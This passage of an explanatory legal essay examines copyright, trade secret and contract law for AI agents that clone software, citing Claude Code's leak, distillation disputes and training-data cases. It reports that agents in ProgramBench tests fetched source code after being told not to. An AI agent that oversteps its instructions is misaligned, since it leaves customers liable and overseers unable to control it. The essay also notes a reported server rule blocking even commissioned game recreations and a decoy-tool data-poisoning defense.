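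Her treatment of the board is questionable, because its width seems to be a rule: it determines how many squares a player must fill to complete a row. Her reasoning about the appearance of the blocks is more convincing, because Xio could have drawn them in many other ways without changing the game.

The two cases differ in three ways. Microsoft, unlike Xio, had a license for most of what it copied. A desktop has to help people find files and give commands, which limits its design, while a puzzle game can look like almost anything. Xio's screens were also so close to the originals that Tetris might have won even under Rymer's strict test. The *Tetris* decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows the risk of telling an AI agent to clone a game.

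### A photo editor with the same controls

A photo editor is much closer to the Macintosh desktop than to *Tetris*. Its panels hold the controls people need while they work on a picture, and they have to leave most of the space for the picture. Many editors therefore have a toolbar at the side, menus at the top and a panel for layers. Some of Photoshop's choices are more arbitrary, such as which letter selects which tool, but its users now depend on them. ArtCraft advertises "the menus, shortcuts, panels and tools your hands already know".

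That slogan would make it hard to deny copying. It also supports ArtCraft's best defense, which is that it kept the controls so that people could work without retraining. The likely position differs for each part of the screen:

| Part of the editor | Adobe's copyright claim | What a careful clone maker would do |
|---|---|---|
| Menus and shortcuts | Weak; *Lotus* treated menu commands as a method of operation, though other courts may disagree | Keep the ones users rely on |
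| Arrangement of panels | Weak unless the whole screen is virtually identical | Keep useful positions and change the styling |
| Tool icons | Good against close copies of the drawings, but not against every picture of a brush | Draw new icons |
| Help text | Good for whole passages, weak for short labels | Write new text without Adobe's at hand |
| Sample photos and artwork | Strong | Leave them out |

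AI makes the mistake of copying a screen too closely more likely. A programmer who copied a screen by hand would usually introduce differences without trying. An agent can compare its screen with a screenshot of the original and keep correcting it until the two match, so an instruction to make the clone look exactly like Photoshop could result in virtual identity. Because the same agent could restyle every panel in minutes, a company that sells an identical screen would struggle to explain why it didn't change the design.

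PhotoCraft's rough menus and color pickers suggest it hasn't reached that point. Some of the faults users complain about may help in court.

European law leads to a similar result on different grounds. In a 2010 case brought by a Czech software association, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Software Directive does not protect a graphical interface as part of the program. General copyright may protect the interface if it is its author's own intellectual creation. Parts whose technical function dictates their form don't meet that test, which would rule out many of an editor's controls but few of its drawings.

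### Names, trade dress and patents

Trademark law protects names and logos that tell customers who made a product. The names PhotoCraft and Photoshop share only the word "Photo," which describes what both programs edit. ArtCraft can also call PhotoCraft an alternative to Photoshop, because trademark law lets a company use a rival's name to refer to the rival's product. ArtCraft's program icons don't seem to imitate Adobe's two-letter squares either, since Tedium found two people on the project's chat server arguing over whether the icons represented furries.

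Trade dress is the part of trademark law that covers a product's overall look. To win a claim against a clone, the owner must show that customers associate the look with one maker, that the look isn't functional, and that the copy is likely to confuse people. Wolfson also ruled for Tetris on trade dress, but Adobe would find such a claim much harder to win. People who download a free program because they want to leave Adobe are unlikely to think Adobe made it. The familiar layout also saves them from retraining, which makes it harder for Adobe to show that the layout isn't functional.

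In 2015 the Federal Circuit applied the functionality rule in Apple's suit against Samsung over the look of the iPhone. It overturned the trade dress verdict because the features Apple claimed, including its grid of icons, made the phone easier to use. But it upheld the finding that Samsung had infringed Apple's design patents, which protect a product's ornamental appearance for a limited time.

Adobe and Microsoft have also won patent cases over their interfaces. In 2002 a jury found that Macromedia had infringed Adobe's patent on tabbed panels that users could combine and rearrange, and awarded Adobe $2.8 million. Microsoft won $278,000 from Corel in 2018 in a case that included design patents on parts of the Office interface. Adobe's patent on the panels has expired, and the earliest patents on Office's toolbar probably have too. A company cloning a recent interface should search for newer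 patents.

ArtCraft is therefore in a fairly strong position if its account of the work is true and it drew its own icons. Whether Anthropic would share the blame if the account were false is a separate question.

### Corgi's Dataroom: the words on the screen

An earlier dispute shows how a clone can get into trouble over text. On 24 June 2026 the insurance startup Corgi (2026) announced Dataroom, a service for sharing confidential documents, collecting signatures and tracking how people use the files. Papermark, which makes open-source software for the same purpose, soon accused Corgi of stealing its product.

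Bort reports in *openai and anthropic wrestle with white house review process* that Papermark's co-founder Marc Seitz posted screenshots showing the same features described in the same words in both companies' products. Corgi replied that it had used no code from Papermark. *Corgi Denies Copying Code In Open Source Dispute*, published by Open Source For You, reports that Papermark also accused Corgi of infringing its copyright and breaching its open-source license, and that the dispute added to a debate about whether AI-written programs can infringe without copying source code.

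Corgi's denial doesn't fully answer the accusation. Papermark can't own the idea of tracking who reads a document, and copyright doesn't protect short labels such as "Share link". But copyright can protect several sentences of explanation, even if Corgi wrote all of its code independently. WPL had the same problem when its manual reproduced language from SAS's manuals.

Programmers also often store interface text in the source code. If Corgi or an AI agent took the descriptions from Papermark's public code, they copied part of the licensed work, and Papermark's license claim would be stronger. If they took the descriptions from the screen or a marketing page, the claim would depend on how much original writing they copied. The screenshots are good evidence that somebody copied the words, but they can't show where the words came from or who wrote the rest of the program.

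## The leaked Claude Code: trade secrets, and models copied from their outputs

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Within hours, a developer had used a competitor's AI to rewrite part of it in another programming language. Anthropic and other American labs also complain that Chinese companies train rival models on the outputs of the labs' models. Copyright gave Anthropic a quick remedy against exact copies of its code, but the labs depend more on trade secret and contract law against the rewrite and the rival models.

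### The leak and the overnight rewrite

Claude Code combines a model with a harness, the ordinary software that instructs the model and lets it use tools. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic uploaded the harness's original code, not just the version that computers run, to NPM, a site where developers share software. The upload exposed around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, but not the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anthropic blamed "human error" in packaging the release.

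Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, woke at 4 a.m. to news of the Claude Code leak. Jin, who posts as instructkr (2026), recalls in *Rewriting Project Claw Code* that his girlfriend worried he might face legal action just for having the code on his machine. He rebuilt the core features in Python before sunrise, using tools based on OpenAI's Codex, and called the result a "clean-room Python rewrite". The rewrite was meant to keep the information available without risking a takedown, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code*. More than 100,000 people bookmarked the project, claw-code, in a day.

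Anthropic sent takedown notices to GitHub, where developers had posted the leaked code. Under American law, a host that receives such a notice usually removes the material without waiting for a court. The first request disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

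Gregg and Koustenis (2026) found in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that nobody had sued over claw-code by 8 April, and Jenkins reported that it was still online at the end of April. No court appears to have decided whether it infringes.

A lawsuit would have been awkward for Anthropic. The company would have had to show that humans wrote enough of Claude Code for it to own a copyright, even though Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code. Anthropic would also have had to argue that an AI rewrite in another programming language infringes, and other companies could have used that argument against programs that Claude rewrites for Anthropic's customers.

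### Why claw-code isn't an ordinary behavioral clone

Jin admits that he "studied the exposed codebase", so Anthropic could easily prove access. Gregg and Koustenis add that how much he read himself hardly matters, because he gave the source to the AI that wrote the new version. Jin can still argue that claw-code contains nothing protected, but not that he created it independently.

Splitting the work between two teams would have helped less than it helped Compaq, whose first engineer read code that IBM had published. A team working from a leak starts with an unauthorized copy, which ruled out fair use under the Atari decision. The court in Sony was more lenient about a BIOS that an engineer had downloaded, but only because the BIOS played little or no part in the product. A description written from leaked source would depend entirely on the unauthorized copy, and would tend to include the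 program's organization and internal names, which someone who only ran the program would never see.

Unlike a behavioral clone, which does what the original does with a different internal structure, the early version of claw-code had much of Claude Code's structure and little of its behavior. According to instructkr, it closely mirrored the original's top-level files, subsystem names, and lists of commands and tools, but could not yet replace it. Jin had a tool for checking the match against an archive of the leaked code.

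That makes "clean room" a poor description, but it doesn't prove infringement. The Altai test might filter out many of the names, and users of Claude Code can see its commands anyway. The project has also changed a great deal since then, and a later copy of *Claw Code* is 96% Rust. Only a comparison with Anthropic's source would show how much of the original structure remains.

### Trade secrets and what a leak does to them

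American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The law doesn't require a human author, so AI-written code can qualify even if nobody owns a copyright in it.

The owner of a trade secret can sue people who acquire it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, lying or persuading an employee to break a promise of confidentiality, and people who use it knowing that someone else got it that way. It is lawful to discover the secret independently or to reverse engineer a properly obtained product.

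If the owner of the customer-sorting program keeps its source code confidential, the code can be a trade secret. The rule that files McDonald with MacDonald cannot remain one for long, because any customer may notice it. The list of 300 nicknames is harder to classify, because customers can't see it but can reconstruct it by testing enough names.

A rewrite can avoid copyright infringement and still use a trade secret, which is why the appeals court in Altai sent the trade secret claim back to the lower court. Arney had taken the code in breach of his employment agreements, and having eight new programmers rewrite it could not undo that breach. A clean room has the same limitation, because if the first team obtained a secret method improperly, an accurate specification passes that method to the second team.

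Code stops being a trade secret when it becomes generally known, even if its owner revealed it by mistake. Gregg and Koustenis expect a claim over leaked code to depend on whether the owner's security was adequate overall and how quickly the owner responded. Anthropic responded within a day. But Nolan reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and a defendant could argue that a company taking reasonable measures would not make the same mistake twice. Anthropic also told Nolan that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. This counters the suggestion that an employee took a shortcut, but it implies that the safeguards could not catch the error.

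Trade secret law can also apply to someone who uses a secret knowing they received it by accident or mistake. Jin plainly knew the release was an accident. But Anthropic would have difficulty showing that the code was still secret when he used it, because by then a public post had revealed the leak and developers around the world were reading the files. A claim against somebody who first read the code months later would have almost no chance of succeeding. The weights, and any code that stayed on Anthropic's servers, are still secret.

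### Compulife v. Newman: too many questions

Reverse engineering is lawful, but one appeals court has held that collecting public information with a bot may be unlawful. Compulife sold access to a database of life insurance rates, and anyone could get free quotes from it on a public website by entering details such as age and sex. Competitors used a bot to request millions of quotes, then set up a rival service with them.

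In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit rejected the trial judge's view that taking quotes from a public website could not be improper. Proskauer's *Wholesale scraping of public data may be trade secret misappropriation* (2020) explains that the court accepted that looking up quotes by hand would generally be proper, but held that using a bot to take large portions of the database could be improper means. The court relied partly on a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a chemical plant that DuPont was building and photographed a secret process. The court in that case found the photography improper even though the plant was visible from the air.

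The same appeals court upheld a trade secret judgment against the competitors in 2024. But Compulife lost on copyright because the parts of its software that they had copied were not protectable, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*.

*A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) criticized the 2020 decision for expanding the liability of people who collect data from websites, and contrasted it with a Ninth Circuit ruling that had limited their liability under the federal anti-hacking statute. The two decisions concern different laws, so a company that isn't liable under one law can still be liable under the other.

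The bot in the Compulife case collected the secret itself, one quote at a time. An AI agent that probes an online service millions of times behaves much like that bot, but its purpose is usually to work out a rule from examples, which is ordinary reverse engineering.

Suppose the customer-sorting program is now an online service, and a rival's agent wants its nickname list. The agent starts with 5,000 common first names, which make about 12.5 million pairs. It could upload a separate file for every pair and see whether the service merges the two customers. Or it could upload one file with 5,000 customers, one for each name, all with the surname Hayes and the same address, and see which ones the service merges. Either way the agent gets essentially the same list, so the number of requests can't be a good test of whether it acted improperly.

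The amount taken is a better test and closer to the court's reasoning. A rival that extracts the whole nickname list has a real problem under *Compulife*, at least if the list is valuable and hard to compile from public sources. Learning only how the service files McDonald probably isn't a problem, however many tests the rival runs. *Compulife* also gives little guidance on a program on the customer's own computer, where the customer is studying a copy it already has.

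The comparison between a bot and a person looking up quotes by hand may also soon be outdated. A company that sells its service to customers who use AI agents can hardly complain that the agents ask questions faster than a human could. It would do better to limit how much each account can retrieve, which also helps show that it took reasonable measures to keep its information secret.

### Distillation

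Claude Code's leaked source contained a defense against copying a model from its outputs. According to *Undercover mode, decoy tools and a 3167 line function*, Claude Code could insert descriptions of fake tools into its traffic to spoil the training data of any competitor that collected it.

The competitor would be collecting the traffic for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to answer similarly, without ever seeing the stronger model's weights. This is black-box study of a model, but the outputs become training material, whereas someone cloning a program uses its outputs to work out what new code should do.

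In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes billions of tokens taken from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model that did best at rebuilding apps in the SWE-Recreation test.

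The agencies concede that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique" but object to how the companies obtained access to the models. The companies allegedly used resellers and a gray market of proxies to hide their identities and locations, shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning.

The advisory gives little evidence for these claims, and some of its details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released both later that year. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but a court would want the labs' own account records.

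China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory on 9 September. It argued that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and that Washington applies a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry has a point about the technique, but that doesn't answer the charge that the companies broke their agreements and disguised their accounts.

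Copyright gives the labs little protection. Their models' answers mostly have no human author, and the distillers did not copy the weights. The labs' trade secret claim is also uncertain, because they sell those answers to the public. The claim is stronger for reasoning that they hide, and lying to get access is a recognized improper means of acquiring a secret. *Compulife* would help them if a court treated millions of answers as large portions of a secret, though an answer reveals much less about a model than a quote reveals about a table of rates.

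OpenAI's and Anthropic's simplest claim is for breach of contract. Their terms restrict the use of their services to build competing models, and American courts usually enforce similar bans on reverse engineering. Collecting damages from a company in China that bought access through several resellers would be much harder.

### Can a lab object to distillation and still sell cloning?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that can rebuild other companies' programs, but their terms forbid customers from doing something similar to their models. A critic can make a good case that this is inconsistent. The advisory objects to the extraction of "proprietary functionalities", but copyright doesn't protect functionality. The labs spent enormous sums on their models, as Sony did on the PlayStation, but courts have repeatedly refused to protect investment as such. The labs have also trained models on other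 people's writing and code without permission, and defended that as fair use. If they may train a model on a copyrighted novel, it is hard to explain why others may not train one on a model's answers, which probably nobody owns.

The labs' best reply is that they can object to distillation without owning a model's behavior. WPL was free to imitate SAS's software, but it had to pay because it broke the license. A distiller likewise accepts terms and breaks them, often under a false identity. Someone who clones a program without agreeing to such terms has broken no promise. A lab could add that distillation copies a model's answers word for word into the training data, whereas the maker of a behavioral clone writes new code. That argument is risky for a lab whose own training data contains other people's books.

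The contract argument is consistent, but a lab that relies on it must also accept it when the terms are someone else's. If an agent agrees to a ban on reverse engineering on a customer's behalf and then clones the product, the customer is doing to the product's owner what the labs accuse DeepSeek of doing to them.

For games, Anthropic seems to have chosen a stricter rule than the law requires. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) quotes a user's report that since about 27 October, Anthropic's servers have sent Claude Code an instruction not to build "a recreation of a specific existing game", even under another name. The *Tetris* decision would allow a game with the same rules and a different look. The reported rule allows games made from the user's own designs and assets, but developers complain that it blocks even commissioned work, according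 to *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026).

Courts protect the screens of games more than those of office programs, which is some reason to treat games differently. But the reported wording covers only games, so it would not stop Claude Code from cloning a photo editor whose license prohibits reverse engineering.

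## When an AI lab is liable for what its model rewrites

Anthropic's reported ban on recreating games makes more sense if the company fears having to pay for what its customers build. An owner who objects to a clone has good reason to sue the lab because it has far more money than most people who use its agents. The owner could claim that the lab copied the program's code to train its model, that the model or its output contains the code, or that the lab is liable for a customer's infringement. Helping somebody make a lawful clone does not make a lab liable on any of these grounds, but each claim can succeed if the facts support it.

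### Training on books: Bartz and Kadrey

To train a model, a lab copies huge amounts of text and code onto its computers. It needs a legal defense for those copies even if the model never reproduces any of them, just as Accolade needed one for its printouts of Sega's games. American labs rely on fair use. Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on that defense in the same week of June 2025, in lawsuits brought by authors.

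In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, but that downloading more than seven million pirated books for a permanent library was not fair use. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if it had. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files.

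Under Alsup's reasoning, a lab has a good defense if it trains on source code that the code's owner has published. Leaked or stolen code is closer to the pirated books, so a lab that added the leaked Claude Code files to its training data would take a much greater risk.

Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later, but Judge Chhabria stressed that it won because the thirteen authors had made the wrong arguments and offered almost no evidence of harm. Meta's model would not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books. Chhabria thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases because of market dilution, in which a model floods the market with works that compete with the ones it was trained on.

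Dilution could matter more to software companies than anything else in the two rulings. Suppose a lab trains a model on the source code of the customer-sorting program, and fifty of the lab's customers then use the model to write rival programs. None of the rivals copies protected code, so the owner has no copyright claim against their makers. Under Chhabria's theory, the owner could still use the lost sales as evidence against the lab's fair use defense, and might recover those losses from the lab.

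That result would be hard to reconcile with the Sony case, where Canby disregarded losses from lawful competition. The owner would also struggle to show that the training caused the loss, because an agent can rebuild the sorting program by running it. The owner would probably have lost the same sales even if the lab had left the program's code out of the training data. Law360's *IP Notebook* describes the dilution theory as unsettled.

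### Thomson Reuters v. Ross: training a direct rival

An American appeals court ruled on AI training and fair use for the first time on 29 September 2026, in a case between Thomson Reuters and a competitor, Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that lawyers use to search court decisions. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross set out to build an AI search engine that would answer legal questions in plain language.

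In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross trained its AI. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions. The writers labeled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant, so that the AI could learn what a good answer looks like. To save effort, they based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge, Bibas, found that 2,243 headnotes were clearly the source of questions, because the questions' wording was very close to that of the headnotes and had little in common with that of the decisions.

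Ross's search engine showed users only passages from court decisions, which are not under copyright, and never the headnotes. But Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged similar prices. Its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. Montgomery-Reeves held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that using them was not fair use.

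Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only in training. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court as calling training an intermediate step toward a competing service and "minimally transformative at best". On the market factor, Mills's account adds that the court found the market for licensing headnotes as AI training data "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes to train a search tool.

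The licensing point conflicts with both 2025 rulings. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees as harm because any copier could have paid for a license, so the owner would always win. The decisions can be partly reconciled, because Chhabria objected to counting fees for a transformative use, and the Third Circuit thought Ross's use was barely transformative. If other courts adopt the licensing argument more broadly, it will apply to code too. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, sold Google and OpenAI access to its content in 2024.

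Ross also resembles Connectix, whose finished product contained none of the Sony code it had copied. Bibas rejected that comparison in 2025 because Ross was not copying computer code and, unlike Connectix, had no need to copy. He also distinguished the Google case, finding that Ross could have created its own material or paid its contractor to do so, according to LawNext's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup Ross Infringed Westlaw’s Copyrights* (2025). A lab could therefore argue that training on code is different, since code is more functional than a headnote. But it would struggle to argue that it needed any one company's program.

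The Third Circuit said explicitly that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, meaning models that write new text or code. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Rights holders are hopeful, and Madigan (2026) titled an analysis for the Copyright Alliance with the warning that the ruling "Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried". Authors Alliance (2026), a group that favors wide access to knowledge, thinks the court misapplied the rule that copyright doesn't protect words when there are very few ways to express an idea. Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

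The ruling's risk to a lab probably depends on what the lab sells. A customer can use a general coding agent to write a replacement for the sorting program, but the agent itself doesn't replace the program the way Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. A lab that trained on a rival's coding tool so it could sell its own would be much closer to Ross's position.

### Output that repeats code: Doe v. GitHub

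Even if training is lawful, a model may reproduce protected code when somebody uses it. In 2022 anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The plaintiffs had published code under open-source licenses that require copies to keep the author's name and the license terms. They said Copilot repeated their code without either.

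They sued mainly under section 1202(b) of the copyright title and did not claim ordinary copyright infringement. Section 1202(b) forbids anyone from removing copyright information from a work if they have reason to know that this will help somebody infringe or hide an infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so the total can grow quickly for a tool with millions of users.

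Judge Tigar dismissed the programmers' section 1202(b) claim in 2024 because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. They cited research on how models memorize code, but he noted that it also found Copilot rarely repeats memorized code in ordinary use. He let their claim for breach of the open-source licenses continue. The Ninth Circuit agreed in late 2024 to hear an early appeal on whether section 1202(b) requires identical copies.

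The word "identical" doesn't appear in the statute, and some other trial judges have refused to add it. Tigar's reading is still sensible for code that a programmer wrote afresh, because leaving a notice off new code isn't the same as removing it from old code. But it works badly for disguised copies. If a model repeated a 60-line function, renamed two variables and dropped the author's name, that reading would leave the author with no claim under this section.

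The rule has little effect on a true behavioral clone, which has different code and therefore no notice to keep. It also doesn't limit ordinary infringement claims, where substantial similarity is enough. If a model reproduced all but a few of the sorting program's 300 nicknames, the owner could still sue for copying the list.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

A more drastic claim is that the model's weights contain the code. If they do, a lab could infringe by keeping the model on its servers, and a company that lets people download its weights would be distributing copies. Two European courts reached different conclusions on this in November 2025.

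The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, with small errors in places, in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorized the lyrics and that storing them as numbers was still copying. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers analyzing a work, not keeping it in the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, not the people who typed the requests.

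A week earlier, the English High Court had ruled largely for Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, against the photo agency Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, but found that the model wasn't one because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about its watermarks. The losing side in each case sought to appeal.

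The judges disagreed less than the results suggest, because they had different evidence. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics almost word for word, whereas Smith found that the image model's weights held only what it had learned from the photographs. Under both approaches, liability depends on whether the model memorized the particular work. Models do memorize some works, and most of a *Harry Potter* novel has been extracted from Claude, but a small business program is far less likely to be memorized.

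An owner who wants to rely on the Munich ruling would therefore first have to get the model to output the code. If short, simple prompts produce the sorting program's merging function, the owner has a good case in Germany. If the function appears only after the owner has pasted in half of it, the lab can argue that the owner supplied the copy.

### A customer's infringement: Betamax, Grokster and Cox

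Secondary liability is liability for an infringement that somebody else commits, so a lab is not secondarily liable for helping a customer make a lawful clone. This is true no matter how much the lab knew about what the customer was doing or how much business the original's owner lost.

The Supreme Court first considered secondary liability for a copying machine in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorder to tape television programs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that selling the recorder was lawful because it was capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The main such use was recording a program to watch later, which the Court ruled was fair use.

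In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a company is liable for inducement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. The defendants distributed file-sharing software that had lawful uses, but they had set out to attract former users of Napster, a service that courts had shut down over music piracy, and they earned more from advertising when people downloaded more. They had also made no effort to filter out infringing files, but the Court said that this alone would not have made them liable.

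Neither case settled what happens when a company knows that particular customers are infringing and keeps serving them. Cox Communications, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 infringement notices in two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to infringement.

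The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) quotes Justice Thomas's test: a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

- The provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, which means that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

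Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but did not join his opinion (Patently-O, *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, 2026). *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary, criticizes the ruling for leaving as many questions as it answers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) expects the ruling to affect online businesses profoundly.

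### Applying the test to a cloning agent

Suppose a rival gives Anthropic's agent the decompiled code of the sorting program and asks it to translate every function into Python. The result is a derivative work, so the rival infringes. Anthropic almost certainly isn't liable for contributing to the infringement, because its agent has many lawful uses and Anthropic didn't encourage this one. *Cox* suggests that this would be true even if Anthropic had ignored a hundred letters from the copyright owner about the rival's account.

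A company that sells only clones faces more legal risk but is probably still safe. Copyright doesn't protect a program's behavior, so a service that rebuilds programs by observing them has a substantial lawful use. A service that accepts only the binaries of current games and returns matching source code would be much closer to being tailored for infringement.

*Cox* dealt only with contributory liability. A company can also be vicariously liable, even without intent, if it can supervise the infringing conduct and profits directly from it. The Fourth Circuit had rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed, and the Supreme Court did not review that ruling.

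Vicarious liability could be the more serious risk for labs. A lab that charges by the token earns more from a long infringing run than from a short one, and it can read the run, interrupt it or instruct the model to refuse. Anthropic's reported instruction about games shows that it has this kind of control. The lab's best defense is that it charges the same for a lawful run of the same length, so it profits from the computing, not the infringement. That defense is persuasive for a general agent, but it would be weaker if customers chose one lab's agent because it was the only one that would copy protected code.

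### When the lab is the copier

A lab differs from an internet provider like Cox because its agent writes the files instead of just carrying them. The copyright owner could therefore argue that the lab infringes directly, and direct infringement requires neither intent nor an infringing customer.

American courts usually ask whose act caused the copying. In 2008, the Second Circuit considered a service from the cable company Cablevision that let customers record television programs on the company's machines. It held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. The judges contrasted this with asking a shop employee to copy something, because the employee decides to operate the machine, while an automatic system carries out the customer's command without anyone else making a decision.

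An AI agent falls between the recorder and the employee. It looks a lot like the employee when a customer types one sentence and the agent then works for nine hours, choosing which files to read and writing every line. But the customer started the run, described the result and kept it, so courts would probably treat the customer as the copier in most cases. They would likewise treat the customer as the party to a license that the agent accepted.

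The length of the run shouldn't matter much. An agent that spends nine hours writing original code copies nothing, while one that pastes in a stolen function takes a second to do it. The source of the protected code is a better guide to who copied it:

| Where the protected code came from | Likely direct infringer | Strength of a direct claim against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| The customer supplied source or decompiled code | The customer | Weak |
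| The agent downloaded it on the customer's instructions | The customer | Weak |
| The agent downloaded it although the customer had forbidden this | Probably the customer, perhaps the lab | Uncertain |
| The model remembered it from training | The customer, and perhaps the lab | Strongest |
| Nowhere, because the clone contains none | Nobody | None |

The third case is realistic, since agents in the ProgramBench tests looked up source code after the researchers told them not to. The customer would still be liable for selling the result, because a seller can infringe copyright without knowing it, but it would be odd to say the customer chose to make a copy it had prohibited.

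A lab is more likely to be liable when its model reproduces code memorized from its training data. The lab selected that data, and the customer may never have heard of the program the code came from, whereas Cablevision's customers knew which show they were recording. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for much the same reason.

### Anthropic's C compiler and the risk of advertising

Labs like to show how much their agents can build, and rebuilding a famous program makes a good demonstration. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C programming language. They worked in parallel for about two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

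When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had the established open-source compiler GCC compile most of the kernel and the new compiler handle the rest, so that each agent could find the files that failed. Anthropic called the result a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access. That description is generous, since Claude had very probably seen GCC's code in training. Carlini acknowledged that the new compiler still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux, and that the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimizations off.

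This account isn't inducement. Anyone may implement the public C standard, many companies have written C compilers, and comparing a compiler's outputs with GCC's is black-box study. If the new compiler did contain memorized GCC code, GCC's owners could sue over that code, but the blog post would not show that Anthropic wanted its customers to infringe.

More aggressive advertising could also be safe. A lab that told people to stop paying for Photoshop and have an agent build a replacement would be promoting competition. Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) describes the companies in *Grokster* as marketing their product as a piracy tool. The equivalent for a lab would be a tutorial on feeding decompiled code to its agent and removing the copyright notices. If an employee wrote internally that the company was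 winning customers from a rival because its own agent didn't refuse such requests, that message would also be valuable evidence for the copyright owner.

### What the labs promise to pay

The labs' contracts decide who pays when somebody sues a customer. Since 2023 the largest companies have offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them against certain claims and pay the damages. In the versions they had published by 2025, the indemnities differed mainly in their conditions:

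| Company | Customers it covers | Exclusions and conditions that matter for a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commercial customers | No cover for the customer's own inputs, for output the customer modifies or combines with other technology, or for use it should have known was infringing |
| OpenAI | API and business customers | Similar exclusions, and no cover if the customer ignored or disabled filters or citations |
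| Google | Customers of listed business AI services | No cover for deliberate infringement, or if the customer ignored source citations or filters |
| Microsoft | Customers of its paid Copilot products and its Azure OpenAI service | The customer must keep the required filters on and must not try to produce infringing material |

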